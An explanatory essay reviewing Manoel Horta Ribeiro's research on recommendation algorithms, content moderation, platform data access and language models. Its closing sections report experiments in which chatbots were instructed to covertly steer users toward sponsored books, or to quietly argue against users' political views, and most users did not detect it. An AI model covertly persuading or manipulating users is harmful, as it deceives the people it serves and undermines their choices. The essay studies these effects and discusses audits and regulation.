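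The researchers counted anyone who posted even once as having joined. Some of these people may have gone to the forum to continue an argument, which would also explain why toxic replies seemed so effective. The matched people may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. In a stricter test that compared only people whose comments consisted of the same link, the effect across the three communities fell to 1.3 points.

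Even if the researchers' estimates are taken at face value, contact accounts for only 7.2% of new members in Incels, 3.1% in GenderCritical and 2.3% in The_Donald. The study does not show how the other new members arrived.

### Rare users, older algorithms and creators

Recommendations that are harmless on average can still seriously harm a few people. The bot experiment partly addresses this concern, because the researchers deliberately included many heavy far-right viewers, and the recommender moderated their viewing most. But the rabbit-hole claim is about people who are not yet heavy viewers. If YouTube led one centrist in 1,000 toward extremism, a sample of 32 centrist histories would have about a 3% chance of including such a person.

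The bots also tested YouTube in early 2023, after the company had changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said the change cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that their results apply only to the period after the change, since nobody outside YouTube can recreate the old system. Critics writing in 2018 may therefore have been right about the earlier algorithm.

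A harder problem is that recommendations affect what creators make. If YouTube rewards angry political videos, creators will produce more of them, and they will make up more of the catalog every user chooses from. The experiment cannot detect this because all four bots face the same catalog. Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that blaming either the algorithm or human nature is a mistake, because users, creators and algorithms all adapt to one another. In the paradox paper, Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors suggest that future models include changing preferences and creators' incentives, but the bot experiment measures neither.

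### Independent tests on YouTube, X and TikTok

Other researchers have largely confirmed his findings about YouTube. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own choices. They also found "rabbit holes", by which they mean runs of videos on similar subjects that need not become more extreme.

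In a late 2020 study, 1,639 people used their own YouTube accounts. Half chose videos freely and half followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. According to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), neither group's recommendations became steadily more extreme, but they drifted toward moderately conservative videos whatever the user's politics. That drift is a real effect of the algorithm or the catalog, and it doesn't fully fit the idea that recommendations only have a moderating influence.

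Testing whether recommendations change people's views requires a different kind of experiment. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes one in which people chose up to five YouTube videos in a sitting. Some got mostly recommendations that matched the slant of the previous video, while others got an even mix. The difference had little effect on their political attitudes, but a single sitting is a weak test of a process that supposedly takes months.

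*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect from a longer experiment, which randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and they followed more conservative activists. But the experiment detected no effect on which party people identified with.

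The X experiment is the strongest evidence here that a feed can change opinion, though a shift in priorities is far from radicalization. It also limits what we can conclude from the bots on YouTube. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos to them within about 40 views, but switching off X's algorithm did little to change people's opinions.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots leaned Republican. The researchers built models to check whether the videos' popularity could explain this. Like the early YouTube audits, the study measures what the platform recommends but not how the recommendations affect users. Even so, the results from X and TikTok are a good reason not to extend Horta Ribeiro's conclusion about YouTube to other platforms.

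### Short videos and time on the phone

Horta Ribeiro doubts the rabbit-hole claim, but he also criticizes platform design. In posts on Bluesky, he wrote that social media feeds are optimized for engagement and often conflict with what users intend (Horta Ribeiro, 2025). He also co-authored *Short-Form Video Platforms Drive Mobile Overuse* (Maarouf, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on apps like TikTok.

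The researchers followed 1,764 American phone users. They compared people who started using TikTok with people who started using Instagram or Facebook, at a time when only TikTok was built around short videos. TikTok increased total phone use by up to 17%, or about 28 minutes a day for the average user, and shortened the breaks between uses by 20%. The effect was larger for people who had used their phones less (about 31%) than for heavy users (14%).

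People who chose TikTok may have differed from those who chose Facebook in ways that also affected their phone use. But when the researchers repeated the comparison after Instagram and Facebook had added short videos, the difference in phone use disappeared. This suggests the format was responsible, as Horta Ribeiro argues. The data don't fully support the word "overuse" in the title, because they measure time spent on phones but not whether people were worse off for it.

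## What he recommends to platforms and policymakers, and how it extends to AI

Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors advise platforms to consider temporary bans and to act against several fringe sites at once. But most moderation concerns single posts and comments, and his evidence on these is firmer because companies gave him data and, in one case, let him run a randomized experiment. In his thesis, he describes his studies together as a proposal for moderation "anchored in evidence rather than common sense".

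### Deleting comments on Facebook

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, so others see them only if they choose to view all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the commenters. The researchers treated each threshold as a natural experiment, using regression discontinuity on public comments posted by American adults in the summer of 2022.

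Among people with no recent violations, those whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had another 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, on average. Deletion cut this by 0.12, or about half. Over four weeks, the reduction was 0.19. Deletion also led people to post 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold. After four weeks, the estimated drop was two comments and no longer statistically significant.

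The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The effect on rule-breaking is well supported, but a lasting drop in commenting remains possible because the four-week confidence interval runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more.

Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented about 0.9 later violations per thread, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers excluded the person whose comment Facebook had deleted. Other users got no sign that a comment had been deleted, so the most likely explanation is that threats provoke more threats when they stay up.

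The researchers found no significant effect in threads with more than 20 comments. One comment matters less in a long thread because fewer people will see it. But the data also included only about a quarter as many long threads as short ones, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on behavior, though it may still have spared people from reading them. Facebook usually hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it alone. It also can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the accompanying warning. It counts only the violations Facebook caught, so a user who learned to word threats in a way the classifier missed would seem to have reformed.

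### Guiding people before they post

In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a way to prevent rule violations instead of punishing them. Post Guidance is a Reddit tool that checks drafts against rules a community's moderators write. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and the tool can explain this rule and block the post until the user adds one.

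The researchers randomly gave the tool to half of the people who began a post in the 33 communities in the summer of 2023, and tracked everyone for 28 days.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts left standing | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13.0% fewer posts, yet 5.8% more of their posts stayed up (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%). AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, removed 34.9% fewer of their contributions. Some of that drop reflects a change in timing, since the two tools often enforce similar rules and Post Guidance applies them earlier. The drop still saves moderators work, because they review what the filter removes. Other users also reported 9.4% fewer posts.

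Removals by human moderators did not fall, and among people who went on to submit a post, they were 17.7% higher for those with Post Guidance. The researchers suspect that the tool teaches bad-faith users how to evade the rules, since someone who learns that a word is forbidden can disguise it with punctuation and get past AutoModerator too. They recommend using guidance for people who want to comply and keeping AutoModerator for spam and other deliberate violations.

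The researchers expected the tool to make people more engaged with the community, but it didn't. Users with the tool visited on 1.4% fewer days, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who submitted a post, people with the tool were active on 14% more days, but they had overcome an extra obstacle to posting and may have been keener to begin with.

The communities had volunteered, and Reddit employees helped some of them improve their rules. Communities with more than seven rules also gained more than the others. A forum whose moderators switch the tool on and write only two rules would probably gain less.

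### Who can get the data

Outsiders could not have done either study on their own. Horta Ribeiro writes that platforms have restricted their application programming interfaces (APIs), through which researchers once downloaded posts in bulk. Websites have also become better at blocking crawlers, programs that copy public pages automatically. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

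Horta Ribeiro proposes three remedies. People can donate their own records, which services like Google already let them download. Researchers can set up panels of consenting users, weighted to represent the population, like the Nielsen panels he used to study Parler. And universities, research organizations and companies can share more of their data.

These remedies would help most with questions about what people see and do. They are less useful for studying rare behavior. Fewer than 1% of the people in the Nielsen panels, for example, ended up in the Parler comparison. They also reveal little about what the platform did. Neither a panel nor donated records would have contained the classifier scores that the Facebook study depended on.

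In his research statement, Horta Ribeiro suggests another way around the shortage, using large language models (LLMs) to imitate users in audits of recommender systems. This would be far cheaper than buying Nielsen data. But his own simulation of recommendations gave opposite results depending on how the artificial users chose videos, so researchers would first have to show that the models choose as people do.

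In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides for researchers' access to platform data, and a 2025 Delegated Act sets out the detailed rules, as Del Campo (2026) explains in *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms*. NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research laboratory, compared several regions in a 2026 report and found that dedicated regulation was improving access, especially in the EU, but that current practices fell short of its standard of open, well-documented and easily extracted data. In the United States, researchers often depend on voluntary commitments from increasingly adversarial companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The case for supporting social media data access*.

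A right to data does not ensure that the data are usable. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing program with Meta, waited almost two years for a dataset and discovered only after publishing several papers that a large share of users was missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that such problems may recur under the EU law. Access to data also wouldn't let outsiders run an experiment like the one on Post Guidance, which required Reddit to show the tool to some users and withhold it from others.

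### Working with the companies

Three of the six studies in Horta Ribeiro's thesis were collaborations with Meta or Reddit, which he argues gave the studies a direct influence on products. After he and his colleagues found that approving posts in advance improved Facebook groups, Meta extended the feature to comments and worked to make approval less laborious. The deletion study led Facebook to consider users' later behavior when judging whether moderation succeeds. Reddit used the Post Guidance research while developing the tool.

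Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such partnerships can bias a whole field even if every researcher is honest. Companies can publish the studies that make them look good and keep the rest private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook employees published a paper reporting less hate speech after a set of bans, but they know of no paper from the company about a measure that failed. Companies can also choose which questions to support. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology firms have favored research on users' behavior over research on product design. Their examples include "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing misinformation.

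Horta Ribeiro's partnerships fit some of this description. The Facebook and Reddit studies are both about how to get users to follow rules, which is a convenient question for a platform, and both found that a company's own tool worked. But the Facebook paper also reports that hiding comments had no detectable effect, and the Reddit paper reports that Reddit's tool may help people evade moderation, so the companies did not suppress every unwelcome result.

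He concedes that working with companies limits which questions researchers can study. In his thesis, he writes that companies likely would not have approved his studies of bans, because the subject could cause them political and regulatory trouble. He did those studies with other academics, and says the studies influenced public debate more than products. He therefore recommends doing research both with companies and independently of them. This allows researchers to study questions that companies avoid, but does not address the risk that companies might withhold unfavorable results.

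Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to end partnerships either, because these provide data and help turn research into policy. They call for stricter disclosure of funding and access, independent ethics approval, and perhaps a public register of studies, which would show how many a company had started but never published.

### Language models as a threat and a tool

Horta Ribeiro raises concerns and describes research plans in his thesis and research statement, and he and his co-authors have made a few suggestions for regulators. He has not set out a detailed program for AI governance.

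He asks whether his moderation findings still hold now that LLMs are common. He also expects small radical communities, which already harass people and influence the news, to use LLMs for "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. These groups could automatically tailor arguments to each person and deliver them in conversation. In 2024, he wrote that researchers should test whether conversational persuasion was "worth worrying about".

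He also thinks LLMs could help moderators. LLMs could set up tools like AutoModerator for people without technical skills, detect violations of a particular community's rules, and step in when an argument is escalating. An LLM version of Post Guidance could enforce a rule such as "be kind", which keyword matching cannot. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that moderators would lose some of the control that keyword rules give them, because they can see exactly what those rules do.

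His most distinctive proposal is an "LLM observatory" to track how much of the content on each platform comes from these models. Horta Ribeiro points out that estimating the total is easier than identifying individual cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 80% of machine-written posts but also 10% of human ones. That is too unreliable to justify punishing anyone. But if it flags 24% of the posts on a forum, the machine-written share x can be calculated:

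0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.24, so x = 0.2, or 20%

Researchers could then compare the share before and after a platform changed its rules. The calculation requires the detector's error rates, which they would have to measure again as new models appeared.

### How persuasive chatbots are

Horta Ribeiro, Francesco Salvi and two colleagues have since tested persuasion directly by having 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, released in 2023. In some debates, one side received basic facts about the opponent, such as age or education. According to the working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds than a human of bringing its opponent closer to its position. If a human would have moved 30% of opponents closer, GPT-4 would have moved about 44%. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller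 and not statistically significant. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025.

Newer models do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had prepared in advance. The systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to writing at human speed and length.

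But a chatbot that wins debates may have little influence on people who never agreed to debate it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. So the debate experiments probably overstate the political risk from everyday chatbot use.

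Hidden persuasion seems to work much better in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored behind the scenes, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

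| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

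Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Telling the models to persuade made far more difference than switching from search to chat. The models succeeded mostly by underselling the alternatives. People chose sponsored books more often when the models added caveats about other books and described them flatly than when the models used praise. The researchers did not test a search page with equally slanted descriptions, so they can't tell how much the conversation itself added.

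They conclude that labels are not enough. The 5.7-point drop with labels was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are compatible with a true drop of up to about 12 points. The group with labels also took part two weeks after the group without them, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

The stakes were also low. Participants paid nothing for the book, and the researchers asked them not to look up other information about it. More than 60% in every group preferred a $1 bonus to their chosen book, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. People would probably be harder to steer when spending their own money or defending a political opinion they already held.

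Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could make companies separate recommendations from commercial goals, require independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behavior, or restrict the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. These are the most specific AI rules Horta Ribeiro has put his name to, and the experiment did not test any of them.

They also address a practice that OpenAI says it is avoiding. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said the ads would be labeled, would appear separately from answers and would not influence them, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. That is closer to the chatbot with neutral descriptions, which did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page. To check whether the answers stay independent, outsiders would need the kind of audit the researchers propose.
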